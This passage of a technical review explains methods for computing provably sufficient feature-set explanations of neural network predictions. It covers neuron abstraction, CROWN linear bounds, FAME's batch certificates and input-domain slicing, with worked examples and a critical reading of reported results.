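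A set that is sufficient for the reduced network is also sufficient for the original one. The proof goes through the network layer by layer. At the input, both networks have the same values. If the true outputs of one layer lie within the reduced network's ranges, then so do those of the next layer, because each removed neuron's true output lies in the interval that replaced it. The true scores therefore lie within the final intervals. If the predicted class's lowest possible score is at least as high as every other class's highest possible score, the original network can't prefer another class. (The paper allows equality here, so it gives ties to the predicted class.)

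The intervals must hold for the features that are currently free, so the program builds a new reduced network for each check.

In the example network, suppose h1 is the neuron to remove. With x1 fixed at 0.7 and x2 free, h1 lies in [0.9, 1.2], which gives the reduced network:

- A = h2 + [0.9, 1.2]
- B = −h2 + [0.9, 1.2]

The lowest A minus the highest B is 2·h2 − 0.3. Since h2 is at least 0.2, this difference is at least 0.1. This calculation on the reduced network, which has one hidden neuron, shows that {x1} is sufficient in the original network, which has two.

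A minimal explanation for the reduced network may not be minimal for the original network. If the observed x1 is 0.6, h2 can fall to 0.1, and the difference becomes −0.1. Fixing x1 alone then doesn't guarantee the prediction in the reduced network, so its minimal explanation is {x1, x2}, although {x1} is sufficient in the original network. The reduced network requires more fixed features because the intervals add uncertainty.

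### Refining the reduced network

To recover minimality, Bassan and colleagues restore neurons when the reduction causes a check to fail. For each feature i, the program does the following:

1. Build a reduced network for the current set S without i.
2. If the reduced network proves that this set is sufficient, free i and go to the next feature.
3. Otherwise, take an input on which the reduced network failed and run the original network on it. If the original network predicts another class, keep i.
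4. If the original prediction holds, the counterexample is spurious. Restore some of the removed neurons and check again.

With x1 fixed at 0.6, the check on the reduced example network fails at x2 = 0.5, where A lies in [0.9, 1.2] and B in [0.7, 1.0], so B could exceed A. The original network gives A = 1.2 and B = 1.0 at that point, so the counterexample is spurious. When h1 is restored, it cancels out of A − B. A then exceeds B by at least 0.2, so x2 can vary without changing the prediction.

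In the experiments, the program starts with 10% of the neurons and adds another 10% at each refinement. It starts checking the next feature at the percentage that last produced a proof, because every freed feature makes later checks harder. If it reaches 100%, it checks the original network. The final explanation is therefore the one the deletion algorithm would find with the same verifier and traversal order. It is minimal only if that verifier is complete. The experiments used CORA, which encloses a network's outputs in sets, so some superfluous pixels may remain.

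| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, original network | 208 s | 1,838 s | 23,504 s |
| Average time, with reduction | 122 s | 1,181 s | 10,235 s |
| Time saved | 41% | 36% | 56% |
| Timeout | 100 s | 1,000 s | 10,000 s |
| Pixels left at timeout, original network | 409 | 449 | 502 |
| Pixels left at timeout, with reduction | 204 | 308 | 231 |

The last two rows count the pixels still in the set when time runs out. Without a timeout, both methods arrive at the same set, so the reduction doesn't lead to better final explanations, but it gives a much smaller set to a user who can't wait.

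The time saved depends on how much faster the reduced networks are to check. On GTSRB, an average check took 1.9 seconds at ρ = 10% and 15.7 seconds at 90%. On CIFAR-10, it took 0.35 seconds at 10%, but the time hardly changed between 50% and 90%, which may be why that dataset gained the least.

Bassan and colleagues also ran the search with the rate ρ fixed. On MNIST, 507 pixels remained at timeout with ρ = 10%, because the bounds were too loose to free many pixels, and 373 remained with ρ = 90%, because each check was slow. The best fixed rate, 50%, left 286 pixels, compared with 204 when the program adjusted the rate during the search. On CIFAR-10, a fixed rate of 90% left 311 pixels, almost the same number as adjusting the rate.

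The MNIST and GTSRB networks in the main experiments use sigmoids, which suit the method. With a ReLU network on MNIST and a 20-second timeout, reduction lowered the number of remaining pixels only from 440 to 380. On a small language benchmark with few activations, reduction cut the average time from 0.71 to 0.66 seconds.

The paper's most striking comparison is on TaxiNet, a network that helps steer an aircraft on the ground using a wing-mounted camera. TaxiNet predicts a number, so a set of pixels counts as sufficient if fixing them keeps the output within a tolerance δ of its original value. The method took 36 seconds per explanation, while the VeriX paper reported 8,815 seconds. But VeriX used a different verifier, and its paper didn't report an explanation size for this network, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the speedup came from merging neurons.

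Both the ordinary deletion algorithm and the version with reduced networks can be stopped early, because the set is sufficient at every stage. Bassan and colleagues present this as another advantage of reduced networks, but the difference is only that reduced networks reach a small set sooner. They also suggest that the explanations at successive reduction rates give insight into the network. For one traffic sign, the coarsest reduced network was enough to free the red ring around the sign. This shows that a rough bound could prove the ring's pixels free to vary by up to 1% of the brightness range, but it doesn't show that the network ignores the ring.

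### Linear bounds

Linear bounds avoid much of the looseness of interval arithmetic by expressing each quantity in terms of the input features. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, a widely used method of this kind.

CROWN encloses each neuron between two straight lines. For an unstable ReLU whose sum z lies between l and u, the output y satisfies:

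- y ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)
- y ≥ α·z, for any slope α from 0 to 1

The upper line is the top edge of the triangle in the relaxed MILP encoding. CROWN sets α separately for each neuron to keep the error small. A stable neuron is linear, so it needs no approximation.

To find an upper limit for B − A, CROWN starts at the output and works backwards. It replaces every neuron that has a positive weight in B − A with its upper line, and every neuron that has a negative weight with its lower line. This turns B − A into a linear function of the previous layer, and the same step is repeated until only the input features remain:

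B − A ≤ w₁·x₁ + … + wₙ·xₙ + b, for every x in the domain.

The right-hand side is largest over a box when each feature is at whichever end of its range makes the sum larger, so computing this maximum requires no branching or optimisation. Zhang and colleagues could bound a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. CROWN also works for sigmoids and other curved activation functions.

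In the example network, B − A equals −2·h2. With x1 fixed at 0.6 and x2 free, h2 is stable and equals 0.6 − x2, so B − A is at most −0.2. The linear bound therefore proves that {x1} is sufficient, which interval arithmetic on the separate scores failed to do.

An unstable neuron does require an approximation. At ε = 0.3 around the original input (0.7, 0.2), x1 ranges over [0.4, 0.7] and x2 over [0.2, 0.5], so x1 − x2 lies between −0.1 and 0.5. The weight of h2 in B − A is negative, which calls for the lower line. With α = 1, this line is h2 ≥ x1 − x2, and the bound becomes

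B − A ≤ −2·x1 + 2·x2.

With α = 0, the line is h2 ≥ 0 and the bound is B − A ≤ 0. Both bounds are correct, but only the first is useful, because the second proves nothing under the strict rule for ties, even with both features fixed.

### One certificate for a whole batch

Features that pass separate checks can't safely be freed together. Boumazouza and colleagues solve this problem in FAME by using the linear bound itself, which contains more information than a yes-or-no answer.

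They split the bound into its value at the observed input and the most each feature can add when it changes. In the example at ε = 0.3, the bound on B − A is −2·0.7 + 2·0.2 = −1.0 at the input. Lowering x1 by 0.3 adds 0.6, and so does raising x2 by 0.3.

| Freed features | Upper bound on B − A | Result |
|---|---|---|
| none | −1.0 | A wins |
| x1 | −0.4 | A wins |
| x2 | −0.4 | A wins |
| x1 and x2 | 0.2 | undecided |

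Either feature can vary, but the bound doesn't permit both, which is the right answer here.

With more than two classes, there is one bound for each rival class. Let bᵢ be the bound on rival i's lead over the predicted class at the observed input, and let cᵢⱼ be the most that feature j can add to it. For a set F of freed features, the batch certificate is

Φ(F) = the largest value, over all rivals i, of bᵢ + (the sum of cᵢⱼ for every j in F).

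If Φ(F) is negative, no other class can reach the predicted class's score, even when all the features in F vary at the same time. This guarantee covers interactions between features because the linear bound holds for every input in the domain, including those where many features change together. In effect, the bound replaces the network with a conservative additive model in which each freed feature contributes a fixed amount.

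FAME also accepts Φ(F) = 0, although the paper counts a prediction as kept only if its class scores strictly higher than all others. In the example, each feature adds 0.5 at ε = 0.25, so freeing both gives −1.0 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 0. FAME would therefore free both, even though the classes tie at (0.45, 0.45). Requiring Φ(F) < 0 would fix this.

### Choosing the batch as a knapsack problem

The aim is now to free as many features as possible while keeping Φ(F) within its limit, which is a knapsack problem. Each rival class has a capacity, −bᵢ, and each freed feature uses some of every capacity. With one rival, it is best to free the features that use the least capacity first, as in a neural additive model. With several rivals, a feature may use little of one capacity and much of another, and finding the best selection is NP-hard.

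FAME can use a MILP solver for this selection, but its standard method is greedy. For each feature, it divides the cost by the budget for every rival and takes the largest of these fractions. It then adds the feature whose largest fraction is smallest. The paper illustrates the first step with three features and two rivals, whose budgets are 10 and 20:

| Feature | Cost for rival 1 | Cost for rival 2 | Largest fraction of a budget |
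|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |

The greedy method frees feature 3 and then feature 1, which together use 5 of the first budget and 11 of the second. Freeing feature 2 as well would raise the first total to 12, so feature 2 stays fixed.

This knapsack problem is much easier to solve than a MILP check of the network because it no longer includes the neurons. In a single round on four image classifiers, the greedy method was 9 to 13 times faster than the solver, and its explanations were only 6 to 9 pixels larger on average.

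### Limiting how many features vary

The certificate fails if its initial bound is too loose. When every pixel can vary, the neurons' sums have wide ranges and the straight lines lie far from the true ReLUs. The bound can then allow a rival class to score higher even at the observed input, where the rival's actual score is clearly lower. In that case bᵢ is positive and FAME can't free any pixels.

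To avoid this, FAME computes the bounds over a smaller domain, in which any set of up to m features may differ from their observed values. These bounds are tighter because changing m pixels can shift a neuron's sum less than changing all 784, and they remain valid for any batch of up to m features.

In the example at ε = 0.3, setting m = 1 means that either x1 falls to 0.4 or x2 rises to 0.5, but not both. The difference x1 − x2 then stays between 0.2 and 0.5, so h2 is stable and the linear bound is exact.

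The full procedure repeats this step:

1. For each m from 1 to the number of features still fixed, compute new bounds and select a batch greedily.
2. Free the largest batch found. From then on, these features can vary in addition to the m new ones.
3. Repeat until no batch can be freed.
4. Test the remaining features individually, again with CROWN.

In the example, the first round frees one feature, say x2. The second round must allow x1 and x2 to vary together, so the bound rises to 0.2 and the procedure stops with {x1}.

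The batches do not need a traversal order chosen in advance, because each round ranks the features again by their costs. The individual tests at the end still follow one, although Boumazouza and colleagues say that no traversal order is needed.

### Distance to minimality

FAME produces an "abstract minimal explanation", which means CROWN can't free any of the remaining features. A stronger verifier might free some of them, so the paper also measures how far the result could be from a true abductive explanation.

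It first runs an adversarial attack for each remaining feature, searching for a counterexample in which that feature varies along with those already freed. If the attack succeeds, the feature must stay in the explanation. These attacks can run in parallel, and they complement the bounds because a larger domain makes bounds looser but gives an attack more room to find a counterexample. The features that neither CROWN nor the attacks can settle form the candidate set, which VeriX+ then tests with the exact verifier Marabou.

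The comparison with VeriX+ uses ε = 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for GTSRB. FC stands for a fully connected network and CNN for a convolutional one.

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME | Candidate set | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-FC | 280.2 pixels, 13.9 s | 225.1 pixels, 8.8 s | 44.2 | 224.4 pixels, 13.7 s |
| MNIST-CNN | 159.8 pixels, 56.7 s | 122.1 pixels, 5.6 s | 104.1 | 113.5 pixels, 33.8 s |
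| GTSRB-FC | 313.4 pixels, 56.2 s | 332.7 pixels, 5.3 s | 11.9 | 332.7 pixels, 9.3 s |
| GTSRB-CNN | 338.3 pixels, 185.0 s | 322.4 pixels, 7.4 s | 219.6 | 322.4 pixels, 138.1 s |

FAME alone was faster than VeriX+ on all four networks, and 25 times faster on GTSRB-CNN. Much of this advantage disappears when the explanation must also be truly minimal. On MNIST-FC the combined method took as long as VeriX+ alone, and on GTSRB-CNN it saved about a quarter of the time.

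The paper gives the size of the candidate set as the distance to minimality, but this is only an upper limit. On MNIST-FC, an average of 44 pixels were undecided, and the exact verifier removed fewer than one of them. On GTSRB-CNN, it removed none of about 220. CROWN's results were therefore much closer to minimal than the candidate set sizes imply. The largest gap was about nine pixels, on MNIST-CNN.

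FAME's advantage in explanation size is less clear. Boumazouza and colleagues state that FAME "consistently" gives smaller explanations than VeriX+, but on GTSRB-FC its explanations averaged 333 pixels, compared with 313 for VeriX+. They explain that when FAME finds no valid batch, it falls back on a binary search with CROWN, which frees fewer pixels than the same search with Marabou. This may not fully explain the difference, since a single round of the greedy method gave 243 pixels on the same network, and the repeated rounds, which are meant to shrink the explanation, made it larger.

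The VeriX+ baseline on MNIST also differs from earlier results, with explanations averaging 280 and 160 pixels on the two networks. Wu, Li and colleagues reported averages of 180 and 101 for what appear to be the same networks at the same ε. FAME's final averages of 224 and 114 are smaller than this baseline but larger than the earlier figures. A different selection of images might explain the difference, so the size comparison on MNIST needs replication.

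### A residual network

The abstract describes FAME as the first method to scale to large neural networks while reducing explanation size. The four networks in the main comparison have only 20 ReLUs each, so the evidence for this claim comes from an additional experiment on ResNet-2B, a compact residual network (one in which some connections skip layers) with five convolutional and two fully connected layers. It classifies CIFAR-10 images and was trained to resist adversarial changes of up to 2/255, the same ε used in the experiment. VeriX+ with Marabou ran out of time or memory on this network.

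| Version of FAME | Pixels freed, out of 1,024 |
|---|---|
| One round, no limit on m | 5.5 |
| Repeated rounds with a limit on m | 476.4 |
| Full procedure, with individual tests | 240.8 |

The first two rows show that the limit on m matters in a deeper network, because without it CROWN's bounds were too loose to free more than a few pixels. The repeated rounds took about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre GPU, partly because FAME may have to recompute the bounds for hundreds of values of m in each round.

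The third row is hard to reconcile with the second. The individual tests can only free additional pixels, so the full procedure should free at least 476 pixels on the same images. The paper describes the lower figure as an average "across the full dataset", which suggests that the two rows cover different images, but it doesn't state this directly.

If the second row is right, the average explanation still contains 548 pixels, or 783 if the third is right. Either would be a valid guarantee, but an explanation that includes more than half of the image does little to identify which pixels mattered. The exact verifier couldn't finish on this network, so nobody knows how many of these pixels are superfluous. Boumazouza and colleagues attribute the large explanations mainly to CROWN's loose bounds on deep networks, and propose replacing it with α-CROWN, which optimises the slopes α instead of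 choosing them by a fixed rule.

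## Splitting the input domain into subdomains

Bounds become loose when features range over wide intervals, and splitting the domain makes those intervals narrower. When the observed x1 in the example network was 0.6 instead of 0.7, interval arithmetic over the whole range of x2 failed to prove that A wins. Cutting that range at 0.35 is enough to repair the proof:

- For x2 from 0.2 to 0.35, A is at least 1.05 and B is at most 0.7.
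- For x2 from 0.35 to 0.5, A is at least 1.05 and B is at most 1.0.

A wins in both halves, and together the halves contain every value of x2, so fixing x1 alone is sufficient.

Queiroz and colleagues use the same idea to speed up an exact MILP solver. Before explaining any prediction, they cut the ranges of up to three features in half, then simplify the network's constraints separately in each subdomain. They call this slicing and believe they were the first to use it for explanations. They presented it at a Brazilian conference in September 2025.

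### Slicing as a way to shrink networks

Lahav and Katz (2021) introduced the technique in *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification* to make networks small enough for devices with little computing power. Their program looks for ReLUs it can replace with a linear function without changing the network's output. The simplest candidates are stable neurons, but few neurons are stable over a whole input domain. Lahav and Katz therefore split the domain into subdomains and simplify a separate copy of the network for each one. To process an input, the device finds the subdomain that contains it and runs only the simplified network for that subdomain.

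Lahav and Katz tested this on ACAS Xu, the five-feature collision-avoidance networks that Huang and Marques-Silva also used. Only 4.2% of the neurons were stable over the whole domain. Lahav and Katz then cut each feature's range into eight equal parts, which gives 8^5 = 32,768 subdomains. MILP bounds alone showed that 67.3% of the neurons were stable in the average subdomain. They also ran a verifier on 50 random subdomains, which raised the share to 70.2%. The program could replace another 12.3% of the neurons without changing the predicted class.

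In some subdomains the program removed every ReLU, so the network was a linear function there, while in another it removed only 58% of the neurons.

A manufacturer has to simplify a network only once, so Lahav and Katz could allow up to four hours for each verification query. Computing explanations requires solving a new problem for every feature of every input, and splitting the domain may mean solving each problem in many subdomains. Queiroz and colleagues therefore stop at three cuts, which produce eight subdomains.

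### Why the explanation stays the same

As before, v is the observed input, c its predicted class and S a set of features. If the subdomains D₁, …, Dₘ together cover the input domain D, then S is sufficient over D exactly when it is sufficient over every Dⱼ.

The proof has two directions:

- If S is sufficient over D, it is also sufficient over every Dⱼ, because shrinking the domain preserves sufficiency.
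- If S is sufficient over every subdomain, take any x in D that agrees with v on S. Because the subdomains cover D, x is in at least one of them, so the network predicts c at x.

Queiroz and colleagues prove this for one halved feature and then for two, but the argument works for any number of cuts in any position. The subdomains may overlap, and in their method the two halves share the midpoint. A subdomain doesn't have to contain the observed input v. The only requirement is that the subdomains leave no gap, since a gap could contain a counterexample.

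Keeping a feature takes less work than freeing it, because a counterexample in one subdomain is also a counterexample over the whole domain. Once the program finds one, it can keep the feature and skip the remaining subdomains. To free the feature, it needs a proof in every subdomain. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis et al., 2026) applies the same rule to verification queries in general.

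In the example network, the program can test x1 by fixing x2 at 0.2 and splitting x1's range in half at 0.35. A wins everywhere in the upper half, because x1 is always larger than x2 there, but the lower half contains a tie at x1 = 0.1. The program therefore needs only one solver call to decide that x1 has to stay if it starts with the lower half. Starting with the upper half means first proving that A wins there, which doesn't affect the decision.

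Slicing doesn't change the answer to any test, so the deletion algorithm makes the same decisions and returns the same explanation. This assumes the same traversal order and a complete solver with enough time to finish. With an incomplete method, slicing can turn an "unknown" into a proof, as in the interval example above, and the algorithm may then free features that it would otherwise have kept.

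#### Checking that the subdomains leave no gap

A program can split an interval incorrectly, even though it is easy to see on paper that two halves cover the whole. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof for the step that splits the domain in the verifier VERAPAK. The proof shows that cutting each of M features into d parts gives d^M boxes, which fill the original box and overlap only at their edges.

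Their checker shows that the boxes cover the original box by verifying that they lie inside it, that their interiors don't overlap, and that their volumes add up to its volume. To use this argument for explanations, one would have to leave the fixed features out of the volume calculation. A fixed feature gives the box zero width in one direction, so every volume would be zero and the sums would match whether or not the boxes covered the original.

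The proof also assumes exact real numbers, but VERAPAK's Python code rounds. The code calculates the upper end of one part and the lower end of the next with different formulas, so rounding could leave a tiny gap between them. Davis and colleagues look for mismatches between the code and the proof by running the code on many generated inputs, but this can't prove that the two always match. The slicing method avoids such gaps because both halves use the same number for the midpoint where they meet.

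### How a cut removes a binary variable

Queiroz and colleagues illustrate slicing with a network in which x1 ranges over [0.2, 0.7] and x2 over [0.2, 0.5]. Two hidden ReLUs receive these sums:

- y1 = −x1 + 2·x2
- y2 = x1 − x2

They cut x2's range at its midpoint, 0.35:

| Range of x2 | Range of y1 | Range of y2 | Binary variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.5 (whole) | −0.3 to 0.8 | −0.3 to 0.5 | 2 |
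| 0.2 to 0.35 | −0.3 to 0.5 | −0.15 to 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.35 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.8 | −0.3 to 0.35 | 1 |

In the upper half, y1 is never negative, so its ReLU is stable and needs no binary variable.

In the lower half, both neurons remain unstable, but their ranges are narrower, which shrinks the triangles in the solver's relaxed problem. For a sum between l and u, the triangle's area is −l·u/2, which falls from 0.12 to 0.075 for y1 and from 0.075 to 0.0375 for y2. Slicing can therefore save time even in a subdomain where it removes no binary variables.

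### What slicing costs

Slicing k features creates 2^k subdomains, but the solver doesn't have to work on all of them in every test. If a sliced feature is still fixed, only the half that contains its observed value matters. At the example network's original input, x1 is 0.7. If the program slices x1 at 0.35 while x1 is still fixed, the lower half requires both x1 = 0.7 and x1 ≤ 0.35. These constraints contradict each other, so the solver can reject that half immediately. The number of real subproblems in a test is therefore 2^f, where f is the number of sliced features that are free at that point, including the one being tested. (If an observed value lies exactly on a cut, both halves remain.)

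The traversal order affects the total number of subproblems. Suppose the program slices three of 13 features and eventually frees all three. If it tests those three first, their tests involve 2, 4 and 8 subproblems, and each of the other ten tests involves 8, for a total of 94. If it tests them last, the total is 24, compared with 13 without slicing.

Slicing saves time only if the subproblems are enough easier to make up for their number. With b binary variables, the solver may have to examine 2^b combinations in the worst case. If slicing removes rⱼ of these variables in subdomain j, up to 2^(b − rⱼ) combinations remain there. Adding these up and dividing by 2^b shows that slicing reduces the worst-case total only if

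2^(−r₁) + 2^(−r₂) + … + 2^(−rₘ) < 1.

If each half loses one binary variable, the total number of combinations stays the same, since ½ + ½ = 1. In the y1 and y2 example, only one half loses a variable, so the sum is ½ + 1 = 1.5, and the solver may have to examine six combinations instead of four.

A subdomain that loses no binary variables contributes 1 to the sum, so even one makes the worst case worse than it would be without slicing. For a given average number of variables lost, the sum is smallest when every subdomain loses the same number. Slicing k features must therefore remove more than k binary variables per subdomain on average to bring the sum below 1, or more than three when there are eight subdomains.

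These are worst-case figures, and solvers usually rule out most combinations without examining them.

Before slicing, the program also has to find the tight range of each neuron's sum, which takes two optimisations, one for each end. For a network with 64 ReLUs, that makes 128 optimisations for the whole domain and 1,024 for eight subdomains. The program runs these only once per network, but the paper doesn't state whether its reported times include them.

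A sliced feature that is still fixed adds no subproblems, and the solver can use the tighter bounds for the half that contains the feature's value. But recalculating the bounds with the feature fixed at exactly that value could make them even tighter, without slicing. Gomes and colleagues do this with interval arithmetic before each solver call. Slicing is therefore most useful for free features, but slicing those features also multiplies the number of subproblems.

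### Results on five tabular datasets

Queiroz and colleagues tested slicing on five datasets with 9 to 25 features. For each dataset, they trained three networks, with two, three and four hidden layers of 16 neurons each. They chose the features to slice at random from the continuous ones, and each larger selection included the smaller ones. They ran the CPLEX solver on a laptop.

The table gives the total time to explain all the selected inputs for the networks with four hidden layers.

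| Dataset | Features | No slicing | 1 sliced | 2 sliced | 3 sliced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto | 25 | 387 s | 455 s | 466 s | 460 s |
| Hepatitis | 19 | 463 s | 434 s | 510 s | 626 s |
| Australian | 14 | 6,156 s | 6,017 s | 5,196 s | 3,867 s |
| Heart-Statlog | 13 | 3,318 s | 2,458 s | 2,524 s | 1,974 s |
| Glass | 9 | 218 s | 254 s | 233 s | 171 s |

The largest reductions in explanation time were 40% on Heart-Statlog and 37% on Australian, both with three sliced features. These two datasets took the longest without slicing. On Hepatitis, slicing three features increased the time by 35%.

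Slicing reduced the running time more often on deeper networks. Across five datasets and three levels of slicing, it was faster in none of the 15 comparisons with two hidden layers, in five of 15 with three layers and in eight of 15 with four. On the two-layer network for Hepatitis, slicing three features increased the time from 4.5 to 10 seconds. With three layers, the largest reduction in time was 16%, on Heart-Statlog.

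This pattern is plausible, because the fixed overhead of extra solver calls matters less when each call is slow. But the time saved is small compared with how quickly the running time grows as layers are added. Without slicing, the Australian explanations took 32 seconds with two hidden layers, 150 seconds with three and 6,156 seconds with four. Adding the fourth layer, of 16 neurons, multiplied the time by 41, and slicing reduced the four-layer time by little more than a third. The experiments show that slicing can help on some small networks, but they provide no evidence that it makes much larger ones manageable.

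### Do the removed binary variables explain the savings?

Queiroz and colleagues attribute the savings mainly to the removal of binary variables. They report the average removal for each setting as a percentage, but the figures look like average counts. Every figure is a multiple of 1/2 with one sliced feature, of 1/4 with two, and of 1/8 with three (after allowing for rounding), as expected from averaging whole numbers over two, four or eight subdomains. One figure, 0.13 for a network with 32 ReLUs, is too small to be a percentage, because removing a single neuron in one of eight subdomains would already be 0.39%.

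The next table treats the figures as counts and subtracts the variables that bounds over the whole domain had already removed.

| Network | Features sliced | Extra binary variables removed per subdomain | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian, 4 layers | 1 | 14.5 | −2% |
| Australian, 4 layers | 3 | 22.4 | −37% |
| Australian, 3 layers | 1 | 11.0 | +3% |
| Australian, 3 layers | 3 | 16.0 | +2% |
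| Heart-Statlog, 4 layers | 1 | 0 | −26% |
| Heart-Statlog, 4 layers | 3 | 1.75 | −40% |
| Auto, 3 layers | 1 | 0 | −13% |
| Auto, 3 layers | 2 | 0 | +22% |

The results for the four-layer Australian network partly support the authors' account, since the time falls as slicing removes more variables. But the first cut removed 14.5 variables and saved only 2% of the time. On the three-layer Australian network, removing a third of the binary variables saved no time. Heart-Statlog had the largest time saving, although slicing removed fewer than two extra variables per subdomain. Its first cut saved 26% without removing any extra variables.

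The worst-case formula doesn't predict these results either. On Heart-Statlog, splitting the domain into eight subdomains that lose 1.75 variables on average leaves at least 2.4 times as many combinations as before, yet the solver finished in 60% of the original time. On the four-layer Australian network, the number of combinations would fall by a factor of more than 500,000 if every subdomain lost 22 variables, but the time fell by only 37%. If the removal figures were percentages, these numbers would change but the mismatch would remain.

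Queiroz and colleagues acknowledge that the Auto result points to "other structural changes". These may include tighter bounds on the remaining unstable neurons. The program can also stop as soon as it finds a counterexample in one subdomain, which may contribute to the result. This could matter often, because many tests find a counterexample and so keep the feature in the explanation. In experiments by Ignatiev and colleagues on similar data, explanations kept about 60% of the features on average.

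#### Chance variation in solver times

Part of the difference may also be luck, because a MILP solver's running time can vary greatly for reasons unrelated to the problem's difficulty. *When Solvers Get Moody* (2026) reports 100 runs of the solver SCIP on one problem with identical parameter settings. Most runs finished in well under a minute, but 11 reached the four-hour time limit.

*Mitigating Performance Variability in Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers via LP State Steering* (2026) traces part of this variation to the linear programs the solver works through. Such a program can have several equally good solutions, and the one the solver finds influences where it branches next. Changing the random seed or reordering the constraints can make the search orders of magnitude longer. Adding the constraint x2 ≤ 0.35 can redirect the search in the same way, whether or not it makes the problem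 easier.

Each total for slicing covers many solver calls, which evens out some of this variation, but a few very slow calls can still make up most of a total. The Auto results with three layers look like noise of this kind. Slicing removed no binary variables in any of these cases, yet the time fell by 13% with one sliced feature, rose by 22% with two and fell by 9% with three.

The paper gives a single total for each setting, with no measure of variance, and uses one random selection of features per network. The 40% saving could therefore come from slicing in general, a lucky choice of features or lucky solver runs. Repeating the experiment with several random seeds and feature selections would separate these possibilities.

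### Choosing which features to cut

Queiroz and colleagues leave a better choice of features to future work. The benefit of a cut is easy to calculate for the first hidden layer, where each free feature widens the range of a neuron's sum by the absolute value of the feature's weight times the width of its range. In the y1 example, x1 contributes 0.5 and x2 contributes 0.6, for a total width of 1.1. Halving x2's range reduces this total by 0.3, compared with 0.25 for x1.

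This also shows why slicing does so little when there are many features. If n free features contribute equally, halving the range of one reduces the width of the sum by only 1/(2n), which is about 4% for 13 features and 0.06% for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Halving every pixel's range would help, but would create 2^784 subdomains. The number of features can't be the whole explanation, though, because slicing also removed very few binary variables on Glass, which has only nine features.

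Verifiers that split the domain during the search already have rules for choosing which feature to split, and some of these could also guide slicing. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes two. The simpler rule is to cut the feature with the widest range. This requires almost no computation, but it doesn't take the network into account and gives no basis for choosing when every feature has been scaled to the same range. The second rule is to cut the feature with the highest estimated improvement in the bounds. The coefficients of a linear bound, such as B − A ≤ −2·x1 + 2·x2, provide this estimate with very little extra computation.

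Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, choose a cut by its effect on the size of the set that encloses the network's possible outputs. They point out that a feature can strongly influence the output even when cutting along it does nothing to tighten the enclosure. Slicing is meant to tighten bounds, so the effect on the enclosure is the more relevant measure.

A good choice should also produce subproblems of similar difficulty. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2020) observed that many splits leave at least one part about as hard as the original problem, or harder. Random selection will often pick such splits.

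When computing an explanation, the best feature to split depends on which features are free. Splitting a feature that the program frees early may tighten many later checks, but it also doubles their number. Splitting has little effect if the feature stays fixed. No published experiment compares these options. Moving the split features to the end of the traversal order would reduce the number of subproblems, but it could lead to a different, possibly larger explanation.

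### Choosing where to cut

The midpoint is convenient but not always a good place to cut. In the network with y1 and y2, suppose the program slices x1 instead of x2. The midpoint of its range is 0.45, and cutting there removes no binary variables, because y1 can still fall to −0.05 in the lower half and y2 can do the same in the upper half. A small shift in either direction is enough to simplify the problem. Cutting at 0.4 makes y1 stable in the lower part, and cutting at 0.5 makes y2 stable in the upper part.

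The best cuts are at points where a neuron changes from inactive to active. In the example network with x2 fixed at 0.2, the sum x1 − x2 changes sign at x1 = 0.2. A cut there makes h2 stable on both sides, while a cut at the midpoint, 0.35, makes it stable only in the upper half. But the cut at 0.2 produces the same two cases the solver would get by branching on h2's binary variable, so it saves no work in the worst case.

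When several features are free, the boundary between a neuron's active and inactive regions usually runs diagonally through the domain, so no cut along a single feature can follow it. Such a cut can then outperform ordinary branching only if it makes several neurons stable at once.

### Solving subdomains in parallel

The subproblems in a test don't depend on each other, so separate processors can solve them at the same time. The waiting time is then the time taken by the slowest subproblem instead of the sum. With one processor per subdomain, slicing reduces the worst-case waiting time even if it removes only one binary variable from each subdomain, though the total amount of computation may still rise. Once any processor finds a counterexample, the others can stop.

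Balancing the subproblems matters even more here. Wu and colleagues compare a split into parts that take 10 and 300 seconds with one into parts that take 150 and 160 seconds. The total work is the same, but with two processors the first split takes 300 seconds and the second 160.

Wu and colleagues also tested how far parallel splitting scales. On five of the hardest ACAS Xu queries, the running time fell steadily as they added processors, up to more than a hundred. Slicing three features produces at most eight subproblems, so slicing alone couldn't use that many processors. The deletion algorithm also must finish testing one feature before starting the next, which limits how much of the work of computing an explanation can run in parallel.

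Even with more processors, splitting along the input features worked poorly on networks with many inputs. With eight processors and this splitting, Marabou solved 175 of 180 ACAS Xu queries, compared with 141 on a single processor without splitting. On image networks with 128 to 2,048 inputs, the same change reduced the number of solved queries from 326 to 241 out of 500. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), the verifier's parallel mode now splits input ranges by default only if the network has ten inputs or fewer. Four of the five datasets in the slicing experiments have more than ten inputs.

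Lahav and Katz suggest another way around the limit, splitting the values of a small layer in the middle of the network, but they didn't test it. The equivalence proof would still hold, since every input produces values in that layer that fall into one of the parts. But the solver would still have to reason about all the neurons before that layer.

Koller and colleagues compute bounds using only matrix operations, so a graphics processor can handle 1,024 subproblems in one batch. On the ACAS Xu benchmark, this reduced the longest verification time from 40.1 seconds on an ordinary processor to 6.9 seconds. A MILP solver can't batch its subproblems this way because each one follows its own sequence of branches.

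A verifier can also reuse earlier results in new subproblems. If it proves that a combination of active and inactive neurons is impossible over a domain, that combination is also impossible in every part of the domain. Elsaleh and colleagues store such combinations and reuse them after a split. On 491 queries about a controller for docking spacecraft, this cut the average time from 84 to 44 seconds.

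The benefit for explanations was much smaller. On traffic signs with 1,024 pixels, the average explanation at the time limit shrank only from 849 to 844 pixels. That average covers the 70 of 1,000 images where the verifier had learned facts it could reuse. These facts remain valid only when the domain shrinks, but the deletion algorithm enlarges the domain each time it frees a feature.

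## Branch-and-bound verifiers and undecided features

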